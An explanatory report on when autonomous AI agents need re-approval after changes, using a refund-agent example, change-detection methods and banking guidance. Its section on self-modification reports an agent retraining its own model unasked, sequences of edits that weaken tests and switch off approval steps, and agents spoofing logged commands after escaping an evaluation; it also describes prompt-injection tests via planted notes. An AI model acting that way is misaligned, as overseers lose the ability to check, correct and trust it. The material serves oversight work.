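# Re-approving autonomous AI after a change, and testing it on past cases

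## What approval of autonomous action covers, and how a change can undo it

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that can take actions such as sending a message or moving money. Organisations that let an agent act without a person approving each step generally test it first, then record their decision on what it may do, within what limits and until what date. Re-approval is the new decision they must make when something about the system has changed since the tests.

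Suppose a retailer's support agent may refund customers up to 100 dollars without a person's approval. The retailer tested the agent in March, and a named manager approved it for 90 days from 1 April. On 11 May the supplier replaces the agent's model with a newer one. The retailer has changed nothing itself, the newer model does better on public benchmarks, and the approval has seven weeks left to run. How far the retailer can still rely on that approval depends on how much of the March evidence was about the old model.

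### What the approval attaches to

The March tests examined a model together with the specific prompt it read, the policy documents it searched, the refund tool it called and the limits it operated under. Srivastava (2026) calls this combination a "configured system" in *R-BED*, a proposed method for connecting test evidence to deployment decisions. The term covers a model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, controls and settings. The distinction between model and system matters because a model with excellent benchmark scores can still be connected to a tool that pays out money, a document store that strangers can write to, and an approval step where reviewers approve actions without proper checks.

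Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, reach the same view from bank practice. Banks keep inventories of their models and validate each one at a point in time, which works for a credit scorecard whose inputs and formula don't change. An agent's behaviour also depends on documents, tool interfaces and the logic that connects its steps. The supplier usually controls the underlying model and can change it on its own schedule, so an agent that a bank validated yesterday may run on different weights (the numbers that training sets) today, even though the bank has changed nothing.

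*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studied 35 successive versions of one coding agent's harness, the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls. The agent correctly resolved between 23% and 39% of tasks, depending on the version. Two complete runs produced similar results across the versions, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. An approval that named only the model would have covered all 35 versions despite these differences.

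An approval therefore needs a configuration record that lists the exact version of every component in use when the organisation gathered its evidence. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes prompts, tools, permissions and even approval policies in the baseline needed to attribute a test result to a specific configuration.

Evidence gathered before a change is still true afterwards, since the agent did perform as the March tests found. But *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) requires evidence to be both valid and applicable to the current system and circumstances before it can support authority. If the agent is given a new model, valid test results may no longer apply to it. A change is material when it can alter whether the evidence still supports the authority the organisation granted.

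### Four levels of authority

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority. In lending they look like this:

| Authority level | The agent's part in a loan decision | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves the applicant's credit data | Weighs the file and decides |
| Recommend | Recommends terms | Accepts, alters or rejects them |
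| Act with approval | Issues the terms after a person approves them | Approves each loan before it takes effect |
| Act autonomously | Approves, denies or prices the loan | Reviews afterwards, if at all |

The same model can fill every row. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for treating autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), dividing the cooperative end more finely than the other scheme does. Both schemes separate agents that wait for a person's consent from agents that do not, and this is the important boundary for approval.

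The evidence an institution needs grows as it moves down the table. If an assisting agent leaves a debt out of the summary, the loan officer has some chance of noticing. An autonomous agent that makes the same omission denies or grants the loan, and the bank must later explain the decision to the applicant or to an examiner. Han expresses this as a shortfall:

G = max(0, ρ(A) − V)

Here A is the authority delegated, ρ(A) is the amount of verification that authority requires, and V is the amount that the institution's retained records make possible. Moving an agent from "recommend" to "act autonomously" raises ρ(A) while the model and V stay the same, so V can fall short of ρ(A) without any technical change. A supplier's update can also cause a shortfall by lowering V. In Han's experiment on consumer credit data, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to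 cross the lending threshold, and an auditor who held only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original denial. The formula explains why an approval at one level of authority cannot be extended to the next, but it does not give a bank a numerical target, because nobody can measure ρ directly.

Narayanan and Nagaraj apply the idea in a testing schedule that tiers agents by a risk score, which combines possible harm, autonomy and the severity of the tools they can use. A top-tier agent must pass tests with hostile inputs and tests at the limits of every tool parameter, and supply at least 500 samples of its step-by-step reasoning. A Tier 3 agent needs only a check on the distribution of its outputs. They demonstrated the scheme in simulation, so the 500-sample minimum is a proposal that has not been shown to prevent harm in practice.

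### Kinds of change

The most obvious change is a change of model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, isolated its effect by giving three openly available models the same persona, stored memories and rules, then testing them on workplace scenarios from 12 regulated domains in which someone disputes the agent's first decision. The experiment took 5,760 runs, including comparison runs without the persona and memories. With the persona and memories, the models kept to the rules in 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8% of cases. Two of the three possible swaps shifted compliance, by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, while the third made no measurable difference. Rerunning the same model produced no significant difference. The shifts are modest, and the confidence interval for the 2.5-point shift starts at 0.1, without any correction for multiple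 comparisons. For an approver, the more useful finding is that asking the models beforehand how they would handle pressure did not reveal these differences, because all three gave answers expressing strong commitment to the rules in every run.

A better model can still have regressions, which are cases it gets wrong but its predecessor got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted regressions among models that judge whether a search result answers a query. With one standard prompt, the regression rate was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 6.7% from Llama 3 to 3.1. Another prompt gave much higher rates for nearly every model family. Switching back from Llama 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer version's correct judgements.

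Changes to prompts are easier to miss. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the product around the models. One change added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request) that capped the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line four days after its release.

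The other two changes in Anthropic's account involved a control setting and memory. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long a model works before it answers, from high to medium. Users found the agent less intelligent, and the company reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

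Stored memory also complicates a change of model. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) replaced a stronger model with a weaker one partway through a series of sessions. On one task, the weaker model scored about 35 percentage points higher with the inherited history than when it handled every session itself. A retailer that tested a replacement only with its predecessor's notes might badly overrate it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a memory migration and testing the new model on the old memory before choosing any repair.

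A data or retrieval source typically changes when someone adds a document. If the retailer shortens its returns window from 60 days to 30 and adds the revised policy without removing the old one, the agent finds two answers to the same question. A tool can change its output format. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) reports that an interface in live use began, without notice, to return decimals instead of percentages, such as 0.75 instead of 75. After that change, a rule that fires above 50 would never fire. In that system, a monitoring agent detected the shift in the values. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on evolving tool servers, found that updates mostly lowered performance. The models could still call tools, but the updates broke the routines they had followed, and they resorted to trial and error.

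A change of permission can leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. If the retailer raises the limit from 100 dollars to 500, the agent may decide every case as before, but each wrong payment can now cost five times as much, and the March tests included no autonomous refund of that size. A working credential doesn't show that the agent is approved to make these larger refunds. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request.

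Finally, an agent's circumstances can change while all its components stay the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that a firm tested under stated assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions without altering the model, strategy, tools or credentials, and the firm may need to limit the agent to smaller positions or to making recommendations. A product recall would have a similar effect on the support agent, bringing in thousands of claims of a kind that hardly appeared in the test cases. Shajari also discusses agents that revise their own prompts, skills and memory as they work, so that changes occur without a release date or anyone deciding to make them.

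### Checking too much and checking too little

Fully re-examining an agent after every change is the cautious policy, but few organisations could afford it. If seven kinds of component each change once a month, and each check requires a person to read 500 cases at five minutes each, a single agent needs 84 checks a year of about 42 hours each. That is some 3,500 hours, or nearly two people's full-time work for a year. Automated comparison would greatly reduce the reading. The assumed pace of change is plausible, since Anthropic's three troublesome changes fell within six and a half weeks. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 12 dated releases of the official system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and found that an average of 1,319 words were added or removed from one release to the next.

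The opposite policy takes no effort until something goes wrong, but authority then rests on evidence about a system that no longer exists, and the organisation can't tell a harmless update from a damaging one. A compromise is to check only when the model changes, and Murphy (2026) reports advice to that effect in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*. This rule would have missed two of the three faults that Anthropic described, the lower effort setting and the memory bug, because neither arrived with a change of model. The third, a cap on message length, did ship alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, but it also affected people still using the older ones.

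A workable policy has to match its checks to the change, which requires knowing which findings depend on which components. It also needs a plan for weeks when there are more changes than the available competent people can check.

### The refund agent

Srivastava works through an invented support agent to show how evidence and approval fit together. In that version a person approves refunds even within the limit. The adaptation used from here on removes that step for refunds of up to 100 dollars and keeps it for larger ones. All its figures are invented too. Its configuration record on 1 April reads:

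| Component | Approved version |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's March build |
| Prompt | Version 12 |
| Retrieval source | Returns policy as of 1 March |
| Tools | Order lookup; refund interface |
| Permissions | 100 dollars per refund and 2,000 dollars a day without approval |
| Memory | None kept between tickets |
| Controls | A server that rejects refunds over the limits; a server that confines account queries to the logged-in customer |
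| Settings | Reasoning effort high |

Three sets of tests support the approval. In the first, testers forced the agent's refund tool to request payments over the limit. In Srivastava's example, no payment went through in 60 such attempts, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Srivastava accepts that for a small pilot with human approval but says a general release would need a far stricter threshold. The autonomous version therefore uses 300 attempts, again with no completed payments, which puts the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

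The second set concerns judgement. Two experienced employees reviewed 500 past refund requests and agreed on a reference answer for each: what the retailer should have done, regardless of what it did at the time. The agent matched 485 of these answers. It refused nine refunds that customers were owed and paid six that they were not. The limits would not have stopped those six payments, since each was under 100 dollars.

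The last set tested the agent's resistance to manipulation. Testers planted notes with hidden instructions in 20 of the documents that the agent retrieves. In three cases, as in Srivastava's example, the agent requested a refund over the limit, and the server blocked it. The server would not block a 90-dollar refund prompted by a planted note, but the manager who signed the approval accepted that risk because the daily cap limits the loss to 2,000 dollars.

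On 11 May, the first row of the record stops being true. The server will still reject a request for 500 dollars, whichever model sends it. Nobody yet knows whether the new model would match 485 of the 500 reference answers, or whether three planted notes would mislead it or ten. The retailer must first detect that the model has changed and trace which of the three sets of results relied on the old one. It can then replay past requests through the changed agent and compare the outcomes with the reference answers. The manager uses those results to decide whether to re-approve the agent, narrow its limits or refuse. If the decision is favourable, the retailer restores the agent's authority to pay refunds by itself. Until then, a person can approve each refund.

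## Detecting a change and tracing which approvals depend on it

The retailer can respond to the new model on 11 May only if it knows about the change. A supplier may announce a replacement weeks ahead, or put new weights behind the same model name without telling anyone. Once the retailer knows, it has to work out which of its test results relied on the old model.

### What a configuration record holds

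Detecting a change requires a description of the approved system to compare with the live one. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a common format for describing the harness, which is the software around a model. It cites a benchmark of mobile-app programming on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the gap is only a handful of successes, but it is consistent with the wide spread across 35 harness versions described earlier.

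Their format records the model, its exact version, and eight parts of the harness: how it plans and orders steps, what context and memory it supplies, which tools it offers, which standing instructions it loads, which files and networks the agent can reach, which actions need permission, how it checks and logs the work, and how it handles retries and time limits. Separate entries make it possible to see later which protection changed, which a single line for "security" wouldn't show. For example, limits on file access and rules about permission prevent different failures. An agent confined to one folder can still delete the wrong file inside it, which is a failure of permissions, and no approval rule will contain an agent that gets out of the folder.

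A list drawn up at release is the minimum. Gertler and colleagues also ask for a statement of what may change, the configuration at the start of each run, every significant change during it, and the state at the end. Each change gets an entry with the old and new values, who requested it, who authorised it, how long it applied and whether anyone reversed it. The retailer's record of 1 April covers only the release. If an engineer lowered the reasoning effort for one afternoon, that record would not show that an untested system had decided the afternoon's tickets.

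Settings left at their defaults are easy to omit from a record. In *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, the researchers passed no values for randomness, reasoning effort or output length to the tool that ran their models. The tool and the supplier applied their own defaults, which the researchers did not record and can no longer recover. They logged the model name that the tool was configured to call, but not the name that the supplier's server returned. The retailer's record states its reasoning effort. If the retailer had relied on the default instead, a change to that default like the one Anthropic made in March, from high to medium, would have altered the agent without changing the record.

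### Fingerprints and what they miss

Comparing long records by eye is slow, so several designs reduce them to fingerprints. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and changing one character gives a different string. The retailer could hash version 12 of its prompt on 1 April, store the result, and hash the live prompt before each ticket. If the two strings differ, the prompt has changed.

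*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) builds this comparison into a simulated network of agents. Just before the network calls an agent's model, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved values, and it blocks the agent from running if anything differs. The check happens once, when a request enters the network, so it would miss any later change. It also doesn't cover the program files, the packaged environment the software runs in, or the host computer.

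A single hash can cover several components. *Anumati* (2026) computes one from the model identifier, the tool list and the reasoning settings, including the system prompt. Services that deal with the agent can then choose how strict to be: a financial service may require fresh consent after any change, and a low-stakes one only after a new version number. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) takes the strict position on tools. An agent's certificate contains a hash of its approved tool list, and the agent keeps its access only while

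H(t) = H_cert

where H(t) is the hash of the tools it has at time t and H_cert is the hash in the certificate. Any added, removed or updated tool that alters the list ends the access.

That design deliberately omits memories and preferences from the hash, although the experiment with inherited histories showed that stored memory can change an agent's results considerably. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description (name, version and interface format). The interface that switched to decimals without notice could have kept the same description, in which case its hash would not have changed.

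A mismatch also doesn't show how much has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt and deleting its rule on proof of purchase would both produce one, so someone has to read the difference. The larger gap is with hosted models, where the customer has the model's name but not its weights, so it can hash only the name.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to look for such changes from outside. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to each candidate. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The researchers repeatedly send the single letter "x" and record these values for the first token of the reply. The values vary a little even between identical requests, because servers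 process requests in batches and on different machines. The test therefore compares averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples. To judge whether S is too large to be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle all the samples into two random groups and count how often the shuffled groups give an S at least as large.

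The first test of the method used 290 altered versions of five small open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.915 at telling altered models from originals. A set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the method may not be more accurate. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring costs 14 cents a year with the letter "x", compared with 332 dollars with the algebra questions. Every method had difficulty detecting a light form of retraining that adjusts relatively few parameters.

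The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, even though they counted only large shifts. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three of the 37 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because the weights are published. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

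Without the providers' confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 involved a new model. The method cannot distinguish altered weights from new hardware or server software. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned them. A change that affects only the length of replies might leave the first token unchanged. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and return stored answers. An alert is therefore a reason to run fuller tests on the agent.

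How sensitive the alarm should be depends on how much harm false alarms and missed changes would each do. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the model has not changed, in which the user tries to keep false alarms, missed changes and the cost of monitoring low. A false alarm leads the retailer to run some unnecessary tests, while a missed change leaves an unexamined model paying refunds, perhaps until customers complain.

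A customer may also want to know whether the service is running the model it advertises. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a way to audit this for coding agents. The auditor keeps the harness fixed on a local machine, runs a set of probe tasks on trusted endpoints, and stores the complete traces as a reference for each model. The auditor then runs the same probes through the suspect service and compares the resulting traces with the reference for the advertised model. Each reference applies to only one harness, so the auditor needs new references when the harness changes.

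Forced retirement is much easier to notice, since suppliers normally announce the date a model will become unavailable. But the customer can't refuse it. Although the retailer can keep version 12 of its prompt for as long as it likes, only the supplier can run the March model. If the new model wrongly rejects a refund after the retirement date, the retailer can't run the old one on the same request to compare. Before that date, the retailer needs to save the old model's answers and either finish testing the replacement or have people ready to approve the refunds. An institution that hosts an open-weight model itself can keep the old version running, at its own expense.

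### Changes an agent makes to itself

A change can come from the AI system itself rather than from the supplier or the institution's staff. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports that a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had told it to.

Gertler and colleagues describe how smaller edits could add up. An agent first relaxes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally switches off the approval step for that tool. A reviewer who sees one edit at a time might let each pass, but together they remove both the check on the agent's work and the limit on its actions. To catch the sequence, an institution has to compare the live configuration with the approved one as well as with the previous version.

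Such an agent might also alter or omit the entries that would reveal its edits. Gertler and colleagues want the log of changes kept where the agent can't add or delete entries, and checked against separate observations of the live system. They point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. Independent investigators found that agents had shared ways of making the recorded commands differ from the commands that ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such spoofing, all of it small in scale. A tamper-proof log would have preserved those false entries, so the separate observations are necessary.

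### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

After a fingerprint or an alert reveals a change, the institution must decide which test results it can still use. Shajari writes the requirement that evidence be both valid and applicable as a condition on each piece of evidence e at time t:

χ(e, t) = Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)

where X_t is the current state of the system and its surroundings, and ∧ means that both conditions must hold. Evidence is invalid if it has expired or if someone has falsified it. It is inapplicable if it describes a system or circumstances that differ in some way that matters. An evaluation of version 17 of an agent's harness can be authentic and in date after the agent has evolved into version 18, and still give no support to version 18.

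The distinction affects what the institution should do. If the retailer discovers that a tester copied the reference answers into the agent's prompt, it can't use the March result as evidence for any model. If the supplier has changed the model, the March result still describes the old one, and would apply again if the retailer could switch back before the evidence expired.

To find the affected evidence, Shajari graphs the dependencies from components and assumptions to evidence, from evidence to claims, and from claims to authority. In the trading example, an evaluation of one model supports the claim that the model is reliable enough, and that claim supports permission to trade live. If the model is replaced, the evaluation no longer supports the claim. Whether the agent loses its permission then depends on what other evidence supports the claim and on what the firm's policy requires.

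Shajari therefore calls a change authorization-relevant if it could affect the evidence, a claim, a policy condition or the approval of a particular action, and authority-material if re-examination then alters what the agent may do. Suppose the retailer adds a sentence about delivery times to the prompt. The change is relevant because the March results depend on the prompt, but if a reviewer confirms that those results still apply, the agent's authority stays the same. Switching to the new model is also relevant, and it is authority-material if the retailer has a person handle refunds again while it tests the model. A faster server for order lookups is neither, unless a test result or policy depends on its speed.

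A "material" change, in the sense used so far, is close to what Shajari calls authorization-relevant. Gertler and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any change to the configuration of the model or harness. An organisation that adopts rules from several sources should check which meaning each one uses.

For agents that learn as they work, Shajari lists three possible responses to a relevant change. The institution can confine the agent to a sandbox, to recommendations, or to actions that a person approves, until there is new evidence. It can let the agent keep only the powers whose evidence still applies. Or it can leave the agent's authority in place if the original tests explicitly covered this kind of adaptation. All three depend on the graph being right, and Shajari acknowledges that finding missing dependencies and detecting unknown changes are unsolved.

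### R-BED's impact table

A graph identifies the results that a change might affect, but not how seriously to take each one. Srivastava proposes a table for that purpose in R-BED. For every piece of evidence, its owner declares in advance which components it depends on and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the size of the change determines the effect on the evidence:

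| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"No effect" means the organisation only records the change. "Review" means a person must confirm that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can't support new decisions until someone reruns the test, though it may support the existing approval until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports its claim at all. Srivastava uses "invalid" for evidence that Shajari would often call valid but inapplicable.

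Six rules go with the table:

- E1: Only declared dependencies count. If a piece of evidence has none, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, because nobody can show that the change left it unaffected.
- E2: A claim becomes unresolved when its evidence becomes invalid. If the evidence needs a retest, the claim stands until the deadline but can't justify wider authority.
- E3: When evidence behind an approval needs a retest or becomes invalid, the person or body responsible for the approval must review it. The register only reports that a decision is due.
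- E4: An approval can't outlast the hard expiry date of any evidence it depends on.
- E5: A claim about a high-consequence outcome needs at least one current evidence record. Expired evidence can't support it.
- E6: The scheme does not model the build-up of many patches. Each organisation should set its own limit on them.

E1 guards against an empty list of dependencies but not an incomplete one. If the owner of the manipulation tests declares the model and the prompt but forgets the document store, those tests stay marked as unaffected after a major change to the store. Srivastava treats an undeclared dependency as a defect in the record, but the register cannot detect one.

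The gap in E6 could be just as important. If the evidence has only a "relevant" dependency on a prompt, that prompt could go through twenty patches, none of which affects the evidence, and end up with little of the text that the testers used. One precaution is to compare each new version with the configuration last tested, so that twenty small edits together count as a major change.

Someone also has to judge the size of a change before knowing its consequences. The line Anthropic added to its coding agent's prompt in April would look like a patch to most people. Under the table, evidence with a "relevant" dependency on the prompt would have needed no action, even though later evaluations found a drop. Evidence with a "critical" dependency would have needed a review, but a reviewer who read only the new line might well have approved it, and the change did pass Anthropic's own tests. If a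 supplier doesn't announce its changes, they are even harder to grade because the customer may not know what changed, so it is safer to treat an unexplained change as major.

### The refund agent after the model change

Srivastava applies the table to the original version of the refund agent, which has four pieces of evidence. After a major model change, the test of over-limit refunds becomes invalid, the test of access to other customers' accounts needs a retest, and one monitoring drill needs a review. The fourth, a drill that measures how quickly staff detect a problem, is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the model. A minor change to the server that restricts account queries would affect only the account-access test.

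The retailer's autonomous version rests on different evidence, so it needs its own declarations. A reasonable set gives this result on 11 May:

| Evidence from March | Dependency on the model | After the major model change |
|---|---|---|
| 300 forced requests over the limit, none paid | Peripheral | Review |
| 500 past requests, 485 decided correctly | Critical | Invalid |
| 20 planted notes, 3 requests over the limit | Critical | Invalid |

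Because the two results are invalid, the retailer has no current evidence that the agent decides refunds well, and none about how far planted notes can mislead it. Both claims become unresolved under E2, and E3 requires the manager to review the approval regardless of when it expires.

The results of the forced requests are more likely to still apply because the testers, not the model, made the refund tool request too much money. The review is still useful because the new model might pay out the same amount in a way the March test did not cover. For example, it could split a 300-dollar refund into three payments of 100 dollars, each of which would pass the server's check.

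Srivastava declares the model a critical dependency for the same kind of test, even though the claim is that the server rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model does. The same change, looked up in the same table, therefore invalidates the test under one person's declaration and leads to a short review under another's. Much of the judgement that the table appears to standardise is made earlier, when people declare the dependencies.

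Nobody has tested whether the scheme works. Srivastava describes the entries in the table as illustrative defaults, and reconstructed the example's dependencies to reproduce a published result. The only software for this part of R-BED is a demonstration script. It is also unknown whether organisations can keep such records up to date at an acceptable cost.

### Whole fingerprints against selective ones

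*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on the narrower question of how much work selective tracing saves when the dependencies are correct. It studies approvals of single business actions. In its example, an agent may approve insurance payouts below 5,000 dollars without senior review, and it approves one of 4,800 dollars. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars. The controller keeps a list of every fact, rule and authority behind the approval. Because the amount is on the list, the controller withdraws permission to pay and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. An unrelated event in the same case would have had no effect.

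They compared this selective fingerprint with one that covers the whole state of a case, so that any change at all triggers a new decision. Both ran on 42 scripted cases and on a stress set of five more, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events after the approval:

| | Whole-state fingerprint | Decision-relevant fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| New decisions, 42 cases | 23 | 19 |
| Outdated approvals found, 42 cases | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
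| New decisions, stress set | 74 | 0 |
| Unnecessary cancellations, stress set | 5 | 0 |

On the 42 cases, the selective version saved four of 23 decisions and missed no outdated approvals. The saving of 74 comes from a stress set built around irrelevant events, so it reflects a busy case file more than a typical one. That set contained no outdated approvals, so it could not test whether the selective version would miss any.

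Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and also decided what each approval depended on, so their experiment can't show whether an insurer could correctly list the dependencies of its own approvals. They warn that one missing dependency would leave an outdated approval in force, and advise including more possible dependencies, or asking a person, when the dependencies are uncertain. The cases were scripted and used no live model. Each approval covered one action, whereas the retailer's covers thousands of refunds over 90 days.

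Their controller also keeps a permission cancelled even if the change that cancelled it is reversed. If the estimate fell back to 4,800 dollars, the claim would need a new decision. The retailer could do the same if its supplier restored the March model. The March results would apply again, but the manager would still have to decide whether to rely on them.

### When the answer is the same but its basis is gone

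An institution cannot always avoid this work by rerunning the system and confirming that its answers match. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a research team's archive of 312 records. A program had extracted a numerical limit from the records for use in later decisions, and the team had since replaced that program with one that interpreted the files differently. Liu and colleagues ran both versions on the same files and found that 11 records differed in at least one field. The limit changed in six records and became available or unavailable in four. In the remaining record, the number was the same but the new program attributed it to a different source.

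They then constructed artificial scenarios to separate an answer from the grounds for using it. In one, the underlying evidence changed but still produced the same number. All four stored values remained correct, but three no longer had a current chain of proof. In another, every value matched but the basis for one approval was missing. In a third, the number stayed the same but the decision became unresolved, because the old approval relied on a policy no longer in force.

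The retailer could face the last of these if it shortens its returns window from 60 days to 30. A customer who returned a kettle after 20 days gets a refund under either policy, so the agent's answer doesn't change. But the two employees wrote the reference answer under the 60-day rule, so someone needs to confirm that answer under the 30-day rule before counting it as a correct decision. For a return after 45 days, the reference answer is probably wrong.

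Liu and colleagues also used 24 artificial scenarios, each with four stages of calculation, to compare ways of deciding what to redo. GNU Make, a tool for building software, reruns a stage when one of its listed inputs has a newer timestamp. A stricter method checks the contents of the inputs and the chain of proof behind them.

| Method | Scenarios fully correct, with current proof | Stages run |
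|---|---|---|
| Redo everything | 24 of 24 | 96 |
| Check contents and proof | 24 of 24 | 45 |
| Timestamps, policy listed as an input | 18 of 24 | 47 |
| Timestamps, policy left off the list | 14 of 24 | 39 |

Content checks produced the same results as a complete rebuild while running fewer than half the stages. Leaving the policy off the list saved a little more work but failed in all four scenarios where someone edited the policy. The scenarios deliberately included misleading timestamps and missing files, so the failure rates don't measure how often such problems occur in practice.

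### Simple rules or tracing

The main argument for a simple rule, such as retesting everything after any model change, is that tracing can fail unnoticed. If someone leaves a dependency off a list, nothing alerts staff, and an approval continues on evidence that no longer applies. A blanket rule leads to unnecessary testing, but everyone can see the wasted hours. It is also easy to explain and audit, and it doesn't require staff to understand how every component influences every result, which is useful because few people can say with confidence which of an agent's behaviours are independent of its model.

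Tracing also takes time. In the archive that Liu and colleagues studied, successful reviews by AI models took a median of 737 seconds. If the checks needed to skip a review took 60 seconds, all 36 reviews would have been worth skipping, but if they took 900 seconds, only four would have been. Rerunning a quick, automatic test may take less time than establishing that it can be skipped.

Those who prefer tracing can reply that a rule about models misses every other kind of change, including two of Anthropic's three faults and the market disruption in Shajari's trading example. Extending the rule to any change in any component would cover the Anthropic faults but require the 3,500 hours of checking a year calculated earlier. Staff with that much routine work may start to approve changes without looking at them. Tracing also shows which tests to repeat. After an update to the server that enforces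 the limits, the retailer needs to repeat the 300 forced requests but not the 500 past cases.

For the refund agent, the disagreement makes little practical difference after a change of model. Tracing spares the retailer only the 300 forced requests, which a script can repeat overnight, and both policies require the expensive work of comparing hundreds of decisions with reference answers. A simple rule is better for models because so much of the evidence depends on them and outsiders know so little about what a supplier has altered. Tracing is more useful for prompts, tools, documents and controls, which change often and can sometimes be shown to affect only a few tests. Regulated institutions have less freedom to choose, since the law may define which changes are significant.

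Srivastava's example combines the two approaches. Any new version of the model, a tool or the server that authorises payments cancels the agent's approval, regardless of the impact table. The organisation then uses the table to determine which tests it must repeat before it can approve the agent again.

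## What regulators require when an approved system changes

Regulators of banking, aviation, medicine and driving all have rules for changes to an approved system. The rules differ on which changes trigger a review, who decides, what evidence that person needs, and whether the system may keep operating during the review. Few of these rules would apply to a retailer's refund agent, but a bank that used the same agent to refund account fees would answer to banking supervisors. American supervisors rewrote their guidance on models in April 2026.

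### US banking

SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011, was the main American text on changing models until 17 April 2026. On that date the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, uses "model" only for complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This includes a credit scorecard but not a spreadsheet sum. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

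SR 26-2 sets no fixed trigger for review when a bank changes its scorecard. Validation checks that a model performs as expected and that the bank understands the model's limits. Its timing and depth depend partly on how often the model changes and by how much. A bank might therefore run a short check when it refits a scorecard on fresh data and a full validation when it adds new variables. The agencies also advise further analysis when a bank uses a model for a purpose it was not built for. Monitoring should cover shifts in products, customers, data and markets, any of which can make an unchanged model less reliable. Fixed schedules matter less than they did. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

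The bank makes these decisions itself. The agencies ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. These people examine the model's design and compare its outputs with what later happened. One such comparison is back-testing, in which the bank runs the scorecard on old loans and checks its predictions against actual defaults. Back-testing is the closest SR 26-2 comes to asking for tests on past cases, and the bank chooses whether to do it. A bank that buys its model may never see the code, but the agencies still recommend that it validate the product and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

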